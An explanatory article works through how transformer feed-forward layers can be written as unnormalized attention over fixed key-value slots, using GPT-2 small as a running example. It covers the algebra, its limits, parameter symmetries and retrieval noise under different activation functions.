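# Feed-forward layers as attention over persistent memory vectors

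## Feed-forward layers and attention in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that represents a text as a sequence of vectors and changes those vectors layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most language models since then have used some version of it. A transformer consists mainly of attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. With a little algebra, a feed-forward layer can be written as a form of attention over fixed, learned vectors, and researchers have used this form to explain where language models store knowledge.

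The 2017 transformer had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that generated the translation. Language models usually keep only the decoder (Lin, Wang and colleagues' 2021 survey of transformer variants).

### Tokens and the residual stream

GPT-2 small is a convenient numerical example. It is the smallest of the four models that Radford, Wu and colleagues trained at OpenAI for *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). It is tiny by current standards, but anyone can download it, and people still run experiments on it. For example, D'Souza searched it for the components behind stereotyped output in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026).

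The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. In the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", whose expected continuation is "Paris", a common word such as "is" takes one token, while a rarer name may take several. For each token, the model looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers, a length called the model's width, and adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position.

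Every position has a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer can't overwrite the stream and can remove something from it only by adding that thing's negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this.

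GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, each with one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer. (In the usual way of speaking this is a "12-layer" model, although it has 24 layers in the narrower sense.) If h is the residual stream at one position, a block makes two additions:

h ← h + (output of the attention layer)

h ← h + FF(x), where x is h after layer normalization

Layer normalization shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have mean zero and variance one, and then applies a learned scale and offset. GPT-2 normalizes the input of every layer. The 2017 transformer instead normalized the stream after each addition.

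After the last block, the model normalizes the vector at the final position, "in", and computes its dot product with a vector for each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, so for vectors of a given length it is largest when they point the same way.) The model then converts these dot products into probabilities for the next token. For "Paris" to be the most likely token, the final vector at "in" must have a larger dot product with the vector for "Paris" than with any other vocabulary vector. The 24 layers have to add whatever the starting vector lacks to achieve this.

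### The feed-forward layer

At each position the feed-forward layer computes

FF(x) = W2 f(W1 x + b1) + b2

where x is a column of 768 numbers. (Many papers write vectors as rows and put the matrices on the right, which is the same computation.) The matrix W1 has 3,072 rows, each 768 numbers long. The dot product of x with one row, plus that row's entry in the bias vector b1, gives a single number, and the function f acts on each of these 3,072 numbers separately. These are the layer's hidden neurons. The matrix W2, with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, then combines the hidden neurons into a vector of the original width, and b2 adds a constant.

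Without the function f, W2 and W1 would multiply out into a single 768-by-768 matrix, and the 3,072 neurons between them would add nothing. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoother function that multiplies a number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU turns 2 into about 1.95 and −2 into about −0.05.

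A feed-forward layer applies the same two matrices to each position separately. At the token "in", the first feed-forward layer can use information from the earlier words "Eiffel Tower" only if the first attention layer has already moved it there. A feed-forward layer can also add information about the tower at the token "Tower", which a later attention layer can then move to "in".

Feed-forward layers also hold most of the learned parameters. Lin and colleagues count 4D² parameters in an attention layer of width D and 8D² in a feed-forward layer with 4D hidden neurons. In GPT-2 small, that is about 2.4 million for attention and 4.7 million for feed-forward in each block, or 28 million and 57 million over the whole model. These counts are the basis for the often repeated claim that feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of the parameters, which *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value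 Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives in its opening. The claim leaves out the table of token vectors, which is large relative to a model as small as GPT-2 small. Including the table's roughly 39 million parameters lowers the feed-forward share to a little under half.

Newer models use the same arrangement with different dimensions. The 8-billion-parameter model in *Gaperon* (2025), a suite of English and French models, has 32 blocks, a width of 4,096 and 14,336 hidden neurons per feed-forward layer. It uses the SiLU function instead of GELU and follows the Llama design, whose feed-forward layers have a third matrix in addition to the two in the formula above.

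### Softmax attention

An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which performs the same kind of computation with its own matrices. Take one head at the last of n positions, and let x_1 to x_n be the normalized residual vectors. The head computes a query from the current position, and a key and a value from every position up to and including it:

q = W_Q x_n,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

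In GPT-2 small each of these vectors has 64 entries. The dot product of the query with a key is that key's score. The head divides every score by 8, the square root of 64, and applies the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each result and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives one weight per position:

a_j = exp(q·k_j / 8) / Σ_l exp(q·k_l / 8)

The weights are positive and add to one. The head's result is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_j v_j.

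Suppose a head at "in" attends to only three earlier tokens, and the scores after division are 2 for "Tower", 1 for "located" and 0 for "The". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the result is mostly the value vector from "Tower". Dividing by 8 keeps the scores from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean zero and variance one, the variance of their dot product equals the number of entries, here 64. They suspected that such large scores would push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish, stalling training.

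Positions later in the text get no weight. During training the whole text is present at once, and a mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity. Otherwise the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict.

A single head averages information from the earlier positions under one weighting, which blurs together information that the model may need separately. GPT-2 small therefore runs 12 heads in parallel in each attention layer. At "in", one head could put most of its weight on "Tower" and another on "located". The layer joins their 12 results of 64 numbers into one vector of 768 and multiplies it by a learned matrix, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the projection and adding the 12 products to the residual stream one by one. The heads within a layer are therefore independent,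 and the projection determines the directions in which each head's result is added to the stream.

Training sets the matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V, W1 and W2, along with the biases. These are weights, and they stay the same for every prompt. Queries, keys, values, hidden-neuron outputs and the residual stream are activations, which the model computes afresh for each prompt. Despite their name, the attention weights a_j are also activations. Lin and colleagues make this point by describing self-attention as a fully connected layer that generates its weights from the input.

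Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, intervened on both activations and weights. In one set of experiments, they gave a larger GPT-2 model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". They added noise to the token vectors of the subject, then reset individual activations to their noise-free values to see which ones restored the answer. These changes affect only one run. In another set, they changed the second matrix of a single feed-forward layer, W2 in the notation above, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, and that edit stays in the model for every later prompt.

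### Memory networks and facts

The idea of scoring stored items against a query and returning a weighted sum is older than the transformer. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, built a network that answers questions about short stories. One story has Sam walk into the kitchen, pick up an apple, walk into the bedroom and drop the apple, and the question is where the apple is. The network turns each sentence i of the story into two vectors, m_i for matching and c_i for output, and turns the question into a vector u. It then computes

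p_i = softmax(u·m_i),  o = Σ_i p_i c_i

and predicts the answer from o + u. Apart from the scaling and the separate query, key and value matrices, this is the computation of an attention head.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also repeated the lookup, using o + u as the next query, much as a transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream. In one configuration, a second lookup reduced the error from 62.0 percent to 15.6 percent on questions whose answer depended on two sentences of the story.

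In that network, both vectors for an item come from the same sentence. In *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016) used memory slots that each pair a key vector with a value vector, and the two can encode different text. This suits a knowledge base, which stores facts as entries such as "Blade Runner, directed by, Ridley Scott". Miller and colleagues built the key from the film and the relation, and the value from the director, so that a question about who directed Blade Runner would match the key and retrieve the name. They also stored each entry in reverse, for questions about what Ridley Scott directed. On a set of questions about films, the network's top answer was correct 93.9 percent of the time with slots from a knowledge base, compared with 78.5 percent for the earlier kind of memory network. With slots from Wikipedia text, the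 figures were 76.2 and 69.9 percent. Separating keys from values helped in both cases, but much more with the knowledge base, where entries were already divided into something to match and something to return.

Research on language models has adopted the same three-part form for facts. Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, so the running example becomes (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) defines a model as having stored a fact if it predicts the object when a prompt supplies the subject and the relation. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) includes the Eiffel Tower prompt, word for word, among its examples of factual recall.

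This tests only the model's output, so a model can pass it regardless of how it stores the information internally. The result also depends on the wording. *Recall and regurgitation in GPT2* gives a probability of about 0.93 for "Paris" after "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", but the words "in the city of" make a city name very likely. After only "located in", a model that has stored the fact could still reasonably continue with "the" or "France". The shorter prompt works as an illustration, but it doesn't imply a particular probability.

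A network like that of Miller and colleagues stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris in a slot that a programmer filled, with a key made from "Eiffel Tower" and "located in" and a value made from "Paris". GPT-2 small has no knowledge base, and the prompt does not contain the word "Paris", so the association must come from the weights. The feed-forward layers hold more weights than the attention layers do, and their formula resembles that of a key-value memory. It takes dot products between the input and one matrix, then uses a second matrix to turn the results into an output. However, nobody wrote entries into either matrix, and f is not a softmax. These differences raise the question of whether the feed-forward layer is still a memory of this kind, with keys that match a query and values that it returns.

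## The exact equivalence and its limits

A feed-forward layer can be written exactly as a sum over key-value pairs by expanding its two matrix products, which takes only a few lines. This implies much less about language models than people sometimes conclude, so it helps to see the full algebra before interpreting it.

### From two matrices to a sum over slots

Start from FF(x) = W2 f(W1 x + b1) + b2, with m hidden neurons. Let k_i be the i-th row of W1, v_i the i-th column of W2, and b_i the i-th entry of the bias vector b1. Every k_i and v_i has the same width as x. In this notation the output of the i-th hidden neuron is

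a_i = f(k_i·x + b_i)

The product with W2 is easier to read by columns. A matrix times a column vector is also the sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by the matching entry of the vector, so W2 a = a_1 v_1 + ... + a_m v_m. Putting the pieces together gives

FF(x) = Σ_i f(k_i·x + b_i) v_i + b2

Each term of the sum belongs to one hidden neuron. The neuron's incoming weights k_i are a key, its outgoing weights v_i are a value, and together they form a slot. The layer compares the input x, which is the query, with each key to get a score. It then uses f to turn each score into a weight, multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. GPT-2 small has 3,072 slots in each feed-forward layer and 36,864 in total.

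The derivation used only two facts about matrix multiplication and the fact that f acts elementwise. It didn't depend on language, training or transformers, so the equivalence also holds for an image classifier or a layer with random weights. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same sum for a general network with one hidden layer and studies how far a network's function determines its hidden activations.

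In the Llama design, a third matrix gives each hidden neuron a second dot product with the input, u_i·x, and the layer multiplies the neuron's output by it. The layer is still a sum over slots, but each slot's weight is now f(k_i·x)(u_i·x).

### What the biases do

The input bias b_i shifts a slot's score before f acts on it. With ReLU, the slot contributes only when k_i·x is greater than −b_i. A negative bias therefore requires the input to match the key more closely, which matters when many keys match weakly by accident. A positive bias lets the slot contribute even when the dot product is slightly negative. GELU has no sharp cutoff, but the bias shifts its curve in the same way.

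The bias b_i can also go into the key. If we append a 1 to the query and b_i to the key, the dot product of the extended vectors is k_i·x + b_i. Theiss and colleagues use this notation throughout, and it makes clear that the bias is one more learned coordinate of the slot.

The output bias b2 is the value of a slot that is always on. Add a slot whose key is all zeros and whose input bias is 1. Its score is 1 for every input, ReLU leaves that at 1, and the slot adds its value in full each time. With GELU the weight would be about 0.84, so the value would have to be b2 divided by 0.84. Counting this extra slot, nothing remains outside the sum:

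FF(x) = Σ_i f(k_i·x + b_i) v_i

### A layer with three slots

The example layer has width two, three slots and no biases, and its query is (1, 0.5). The table compares its ReLU weights with the weights softmax attention would give the same keys, without dividing the scores by the square root of the key dimension.

| Key | Value | Score | ReLU weight | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.690 |
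| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.254 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.057 |

With ReLU, the output is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (2, 1), and the slot with key (−1, 1) adds nothing. With softmax, that slot has a small weight and subtracts a little from both coordinates, and the output is about (0.63, 0.20).

Doubling the query to (2, 1) doubles all the scores, and because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), the ReLU output doubles to (4, 2). The softmax output moves to about (0.87, 0.11), with the first coordinate rising and the second falling. Softmax weights depend on the differences between scores, and the gap between the scores of the two best-matching keys has grown from 1 to 2, so weight shifts towards the key (2, 0).

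The ReLU output doubles only because there are no biases. With an input bias of −1.5 on all three slots, the original query produces (0.5, 0) and the doubled query produces (2.5, 0.5), so one contribution grows fivefold and a slot that was off turns on. In GPT-2, doubling the residual stream would not double the query either, because layer normalization rescales the vector before the feed-forward layer receives it. The test compares two functions and does not describe something that happens inside the model.

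### Four claims and who made them

Someone who calls a feed-forward layer a form of attention may mean any of the following, in rising order of ambition:

1. The layer's output is a sum of fixed value vectors, each weighted by a function of its key's score. This is an algebraic identity, true of any two-layer network with an elementwise nonlinearity.
2. The sum has the same form as softmax attention, with another weight function.
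3. A transformer that has softmax attention over learned vectors in place of its feed-forward layers performs equally well once trained.
4. Each slot stores something that a person could name, such as a phrase, a topic or the location of the Eiffel Tower.

The algebra proves the first two claims and has no bearing on the others. The derivation above proves the identity, and comparing the two formulas shows the shared form. Like the feed-forward layer, an attention head computes scores, turns them into weights and sums the values using those weights. The head first projects the residual vector x into a query, q = W_Q x, but q·k equals the dot product of x with W_Q^T k, where W_Q^T is the transpose of W_Q. The projection can therefore be absorbed into the keys, so that x itself becomes the query.

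Despite their shared form, the two layers compute different functions. ReLU computes a slot's weight from that slot's score alone, while softmax needs the scores of all the slots, so no elementwise f can reproduce softmax weights in general. The same three keys and values gave (2, 1) with ReLU and (0.63, 0.20) with softmax. Replacing ReLU with softmax in a trained model without changing its parameters would therefore change what the model computes. Whether further training could find new parameters that work as well is an empirical question. What the slots store is also an empirical question, because the identity holds even for a layer with random parameters, which has learned nothing.

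Vaswani and colleagues compared feed-forward layers with attention in an appendix to the June 2017 preprint of their transformer paper. The appendix, titled "Two Feed-Forward Layers = Attention over Parameters", compares ReLU(xW1)W2 with softmax(qK^T)V, omitting biases and scaling factors, and concludes that the feed-forward network is a kind of attention with ReLU in place of softmax. It describes the keys as the rows of W1, but in the paper's notation they are the columns, because x is a row vector on the left. Vaswani and colleagues also trained translation models with attention over learned vectors in place of the feed-forward layers, and these performed close to the original. The version in the conference proceedings doesn't include this appendix.

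In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) called the rows of the first matrix keys and the columns of the second values. To turn the layer into attention, they replaced ReLU with softmax and removed the biases. This changes the layer, so their equation describes a new kind of layer and is not an identity for the old one. They also noted that the comparison is direct only for a single attention head, and that several heads with their own learned vectors are more like several small feed-forward layers working in parallel. They wanted to build a model without feed-forward layers, and reported doing so with no loss of performance.

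In 2020, Geva and colleagues credited the 2019 paper with the theoretical similarity but left the layer unchanged. They wrote it as f(x·K^T)·V and called it an unnormalized key-value memory, which differs from earlier neural memories only in being without the softmax. This removes two operations, since softmax both takes exponentials and divides by their sum. They also noted that a successful replacement experiment is little evidence of what feed-forward layers do in an ordinary transformer. A replacement that performs equally well may have learned to do the job differently. They therefore presented as a conjecture, to be tested on a trained model, the idea that each key captures a textual pattern and each value a distribution over the tokens that follow it.

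Some of this work uses "attention" in a narrower sense. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) trace the observation to the 2017 appendix in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, but they define unnormalized attention as a sum in which the weights are the raw scores. By that definition, a feed-forward layer is attention only if the ReLU is removed. The wider definition covers the layer as it stands because it allows each weight to be any function of its score.

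Irie and colleagues were mainly concerned with another identity that is easy to confuse with this one. Gradient descent changes a weight matrix by adding, for each training input x_t, the product of an error signal e_t and x_t. The trained matrix is the initial matrix W_0 plus all these additions, so its output for a new input x is

W x = W_0 x + Σ_t (x_t·x) e_t

A trained linear layer can also be written as a key-value lookup in which the keys are the inputs it received during training and the values are error signals. The mathematics dates from the 1960s. In one experiment, a small digit classifier trained for 3,000 updates on batches of 128 images had 384,000 slots for each linear layer. This number grows with training, whereas the number of slots in a feed-forward layer stays at m. This training-example view applies to W1 and W2 separately, and it gives no reason to think that one hidden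 neuron corresponds to one training example.

### How far a layer determines its slots

Without f, the same function can be divided into slots in many unrelated ways. Multiplying W1 on the left by any invertible matrix A and W2 on the right by the inverse of A leaves the product W2 W1 unchanged. The rows of the new W1 can be almost any mixture of the old ones, so there is no reason to prefer one set of keys over another, and asking what a particular slot stores makes little sense.

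The nonlinearity removes nearly all of this freedom, but the slots can always be reordered. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives a short proof. If P is a matrix that reorders the hidden neurons, then f(P z) = P f(z) because f applies the same function to every entry, and applying the inverse reordering to the columns of W2 restores the output. The output is a sum over slots, so their order does not matter. For GPT-2 small, the number of equivalent orders has more than 9,000 digits.

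With ReLU, a slot's contribution also stays the same if its key and input bias are multiplied by a positive number and its value is divided by that number. In the example, the key (4, 0) with the value (0.5, 0) still contributes (2, 0). *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts this as one free scaling factor per hidden neuron. The length of a value vector in a ReLU layer therefore can't be interpreted without the length of its key, and ranking slots by value length alone would be arbitrary. Softmax doesn't permit this rescaling, which would move its output from (0.63, 0.20) to about (0.46, 0.04). GELU doesn't permit it exactly either, since GELU(4)/2 is 2.00 and GELU(2) is 1.95.

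Rotating the hidden layer's scores before ReLU generally changes the layer's output, even if the rotation is reversed afterwards. For example, rotating the scores of the first two slots, (2, 1), clockwise by 45 degrees gives about (2.12, −0.71). ReLU replaces the negative number with zero, losing its information, so rotating back gives (1.5, 1.5) instead of (2, 1). *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies the invertible matrices that can be applied before a nonlinearity with the same effect as some matrix applied after it. For ReLU, these are exactly the reorderings combined with positive rescalings, and for the sigmoid function, only the reorderings. *Relative Representations* (2024) lists GELU among the functions that allow at most reordering and rescaling.

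Godfrey and colleagues also checked this in a small image classifier. They transformed the weights feeding one layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs. The later layers recovered much more of the original accuracy after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation. In a separate experiment, individual neurons in a ReLU network were easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, but this advantage disappeared in layers whose output had no activation function. They suggest this may justify studying single neurons, and the same argument would apply equally to single slots.

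Theiss and colleagues catalogue the exceptions for networks with one hidden layer. Splitting a slot into two with the same key, and dividing the value between them, leaves the output unchanged. So does adding two slots with the same key and opposite values, because they cancel. A less obvious exception follows from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which also holds for GELU and SiLU. With ReLU, three slots with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) and the same value v have weights 1, 0.5 and 0 for the query (1, 0.5), so the output is 1.5v. Reversing the sign of every key changes the weights to 0, 0 and 1.5, but the output is still 1.5v. Because the three keys sum to zero, the two layers agree on every input, even though the slots that are active in one are inactive in the other.

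For ReLU and similar functions, Theiss and colleagues give an exact test for whether such changes can turn one set of weights into another. They group the slots whose keys, with the bias included as a coordinate, lie on the same line through the origin. Within each group, they multiply each value by the length of its key and add the results. Two layers are equivalent when these sums match for every line and the leftover linear parts also match. The function therefore determines which lines matter and the total value attached to each, but not how that total is divided among the slots or, sometimes, which direction the keys point along the line. This freedom grows with the number of spare neurons. In Theiss and colleagues' examples, networks computing exactly the same function had nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity among their hidden activations.

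It is hard to know how often this matters in a trained language model. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) proves that, if every layer is at least as wide as the input, a set of weight settings with positive volume has no other symmetries. Neither result covers GELU, and trained weights may fall outside the cases the results do cover. Still, a trained model's slots are well defined in the sense that they can be read directly from its particular W1 and W2. Outside the exceptional arrangements, the function also determines them, up to reordering and rescaling. Another model may not have the same slots. When Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, a general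 linear map between them worked better than the best reordering and rescaling they found, which suggests that the neurons of separately trained networks do not simply match one to one.

### Building neurons from attention heads

The equivalence also runs the other way, and in that direction it can use a real softmax. Apply softmax to a score z and a fixed score of zero. The first weight is

exp(z) / (exp(z) + 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

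which is the sigmoid function. SiLU, the function in Llama-style models, is z multiplied by the sigmoid of z. An attention head that chooses between two items already computes the sigmoid, and only the factor z is missing.

Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, supply that factor through the head's value. They add one constant "bias token" to the sequence and give each hidden neuron its own head, which can attend only to the current token and the bias token. For a neuron with key k and outgoing weights v, the score of the current token is 0 and the score of the bias token is −k·x. The softmax weight on the current token is then sigmoid(k·x). The head's value for the current token is (k·x)v, and its value for the bias token is zero, so the head's output is

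sigmoid(k·x) (k·x) v = SiLU(k·x) v

This is exactly the neuron's term in the sum over slots. Huben and Morris swap the two sigmoid weights in their informal explanation but have them right in their proof. For the slot with score 2 in the example, the head puts a weight of 0.88 on the current token, whose value is (2, 0), and outputs (1.76, 0). Three such heads together produce (1.95, 0.92), the same output as the three-slot layer with SiLU as its function.

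The equivalence is only approximate for GELU and ReLU. SiLU(1.702z)/1.702 differs from GELU(z) by at most about 0.02. SiLU(cz)/c approaches ReLU(z) as c grows, with a maximum error of about 0.28/c. These errors are for a single neuron, and a layer sums thousands of neurons, so its total error can be larger.

The two constructions map the feed-forward layer onto attention differently. In the sum over slots, the whole layer is one lookup among m fixed keys, and each neuron is one entry. Huben and Morris instead treat each neuron as an entire attention head, whose softmax acts as a soft switch between the token's own value and nothing. The value the head returns comes from the current token rather than from a store. Their construction therefore matches softmax attention exactly, but it doesn't support the picture of a memory with many competing entries.

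The conversion also adds many attention heads. Huben and Morris calculate that each layer of GPT-3, which has 96 heads, would need another 49,152 one-dimensional ones. Each added head needs an unusual mask that hides every token except the current one and the bias token. They show how to imitate that mask with ordinary weights to any desired accuracy, but they estimate that doing so in GPT-2 would involve a term of about 1.6 billion, which they expect to interfere with training. Converting a whole transformer also requires modifying standard layer normalization, which would otherwise change the added coordinate and the bias token. Huben and Morris prove that an attention-only transformer of this kind can match an ordinary one, but leave open whether anyone could train it competitively.

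## How the weight function selects slots

Without the division by the total, the exponential in softmax computes each slot's weight from that slot's score alone, as ReLU and GELU do. The shape of the function determines how much more weight the best-matching slots get than the rest.

### ReLU, GELU and the exponential

The table gives the weight that each function assigns to a few scores, with SiLU included because Llama-style models use it.

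| Score | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.76 | 7.39 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 3.93 | 54.60 |

With ReLU, slots with negative scores drop out of the sum, and the other weights equal their scores.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists GELU as the function in BERT, GPT-3 and BLOOM. GELU is nearly the same as ReLU for large scores but dips below zero for slightly negative ones. Its minimum is about −0.17, at a score of about −0.75. A slot with a slightly negative score therefore subtracts a small fraction of its value from the output. SiLU behaves the same way but has a lower minimum, about −0.28.

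The exponential is always positive, so every slot adds some of its value, however poorly its key matches. As with softmax, the ratio of two slots' weights depends only on the gap between their scores. A slot whose score is 2 higher than another's has 7.39 times the weight, whether the scores are 4 and 2 or 14 and 12. With ReLU, raising the scores from 4 and 2 to 14 and 12 reduces the ratio from 2 to 1.17.

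The choice of weight function can change even the direction in which a poorly matching slot moves the output. In the three-slot layer of the previous section, the scores were 2, 1 and −0.5, and the third slot had the value (−1, −1). With ReLU, that slot contributes nothing. With GELU, its weight is −0.15, which raises both coordinates of the output by 0.15. With the exponential, its weight is 0.61, which lowers both by 0.61. The full outputs are (2, 1) with ReLU, (2.11, 1.00) with GELU and (6.78, 2.11) with the exponential.

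### Interference from the other slots

A large layer has thousands of slots that match a given query slightly by accident. In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much these slots disturb the result by analysing a memory with random contents. They describe the text as closer to a blog post than to a formal paper, but the calculation is short enough to check.

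Suppose the memory holds N slots, and every entry of every key and value is an independent standard normal number. Keys have d entries. If the query is one of the stored keys, k_i, the output is

Σ_j f(k_j·k_i) v_j = f(k_i·k_i) v_i + Σ_{j≠i} f(k_j·k_i) v_j

The first term is the signal, a multiple of the value stored with that key. The rest is noise from the other slots. Zhong and colleagues divide the expected squared length of the noise by the squared length of the signal. Because the values are random and independent, their cross terms average to zero and the squared lengths of the noise terms simply add up. For large N this gives

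R = N · E[f(X)²] / f(k_i·k_i)²

where X is the score of a randomly chosen other slot. The matching slot's score k_i·k_i is the squared length of a random vector, which is close to d when d is large. The other scores are normally distributed around zero with a variance of about d. In GPT-2 small, with d = 768, the matching slot would score about 768 and the others would mostly fall between −56 and 56.

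The three results follow by inserting each function:

- For a linear function, E[X²] = d and the squared signal is d², so R = N/d.
- ReLU removes the negative half of the scores and with it half of the noise, so R = N/(2d).
- For exp(z/τ), where the temperature τ divides the score, the average of exp(2X/τ) is exp(2d/τ²) and the squared signal is exp(2d/τ). The ratio is R = N/exp(2(τ−1)d/τ²).

With the 3,072 slots of a GPT-2 small layer, R is 4 for the linear function, 2 for ReLU, and about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ for the exponential at attention's temperature, τ = √d ≈ 27.7. Dividing by this temperature gives the accidental scores a standard deviation of 1, so their exponential weights are mostly between 0.1 and 10, while the matching slot has a weight of about 10¹². GELU gives almost the same result as ReLU because few scores fall in the narrow range where the two functions differ.

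To bring R down to 1 with 3,072 slots, the linear function needs keys with 3,072 entries, ReLU needs 1,536, and the exponential needs only about 25. With the 64 entries of a GPT-2 attention head, the exponential would give R = 0.003. Dividing by the total weight would not change any of these ratios, since it scales signal and noise equally.

Zhong and colleagues write that lowering the temperature τ improves retrieval as long as τ stays above 1, but their formula implies that the improvement stops at τ = 2. Below that, a few scores that are high by chance dominate the average noise, and at τ = 1 the ratio rises back to N.

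A high R is also less damaging than it looks. When R = 4, the noise vector is twice as long as the signal vector. That would ruin an attempt to reproduce the value exactly, but a language model usually needs only to tell one candidate from the others. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of this kind, in which a network stores a fact if its output has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other.

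The linear memory, which Zhong and colleagues don't consider, still works by this definition. If we scale the output so that its dot product with the correct value averages 1, its dot products with the wrong values scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The largest of these 3,071 dot products would typically be about 0.3. The noise vector is long, but it spreads over 768 dimensions, so it has only a small component along any particular value.

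The advantage of the exponential also depends on what the memory has to do. In *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, Adler (2025) studies how many relations between tokens an attention layer can encode and recover. Adler contrasts the polynomial gap in this setting with the exponential gap that Zhong and colleagues found, and attributes the difference to how the two analyses formulate the problem.

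### What a threshold changes

Zhong and colleagues leave out the input bias, which GPT-2 has. A negative bias sets a threshold that can remove most of the noise, since nearly all of it comes from scores close to zero. The following calculation is not theirs, but it keeps their other assumptions.

Let the bias be −c√d, so that a slot contributes only if its score is more than c standard deviations above zero. The matching slot's weight falls from d to d − c√d. Averaging the squared weight of the other slots over the normal distribution gives

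R = N · [(1 + c²) Φ(−c) − c φ(c)] / (√d − c)²

where Φ(−c) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −c and φ is its density. At c = 0 this reduces to N/(2d). The table shows the result for N = 3,072 and d = 768.

| Threshold in standard deviations | Other slots still active | Noise-to-signal ratio R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,536 | 2 |
| 1 | 487 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 70 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.001 |

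A threshold of three standard deviations reduces the ratio about 2,000-fold but reduces the matching slot's weight by only 11 percent. A query as long as the key passes the threshold if the cosine of the angle between them is above only about 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match. The exponential still has far less noise, but at R = 0.001 the thresholded ReLU's noise is only about 3 percent as long as the signal. The ratio of 2 and the low precision therefore apply to ReLU with a threshold at zero, not to ReLU in general.

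Many current models have no such biases. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU, the gated layer built on SiLU, as the most widely adopted gated design and writes its formula without biases. It lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) shows that omitting the biases restricts what one slot can do. If the second factor in a gated slot's weight, u·x, had a bias, a slot could make that factor constant by setting u to zero, and could then approximate a GELU slot to within about 0.01. Without the bias, a slot can't do this, and no single gated slot reproduces a GELU slot exactly.

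A layer without bias parameters can still have something like a threshold. Dugan and colleagues note that the inputs to feed-forward layers in real models are not centred on zero. If all inputs share a constant part μ, every score contains the term k·μ, which is the same for every input and so works as a bias. If a key points partly away from μ, this bias is negative and acts like a threshold. Trained bias-free models could use this mechanism, though the argument doesn't establish that they do.

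The assumption of random contents is harder to repair. In a trained layer, the query is a normalized residual vector, which need not equal any key. Training also adjusts keys and values together. Two slots with similar keys may have values that work together or cancel each other's errors, in which case the second slot's contribution isn't noise. The target values also have a structure that randomly filled memory lacks. Dugan and colleagues define a measure of how easily a set of values can be told apart, and it predicts, with an R² above 97 percent, the size of network needed to store a set of facts.

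### Precision against capacity

Feed-forward layers don't use the exponential, even though it retrieves much more precisely. Zhong and colleagues suggest that imprecision is useful there. An attention head often has to pick out one particular token from the prompt, which requires a precise function. A feed-forward layer has to fit knowledge from the whole training corpus into a fixed number of slots. They argue that a less selective function lets several unrelated facts share the same slots, so the layer holds more in total but recall is noisier. Interpretability researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions.

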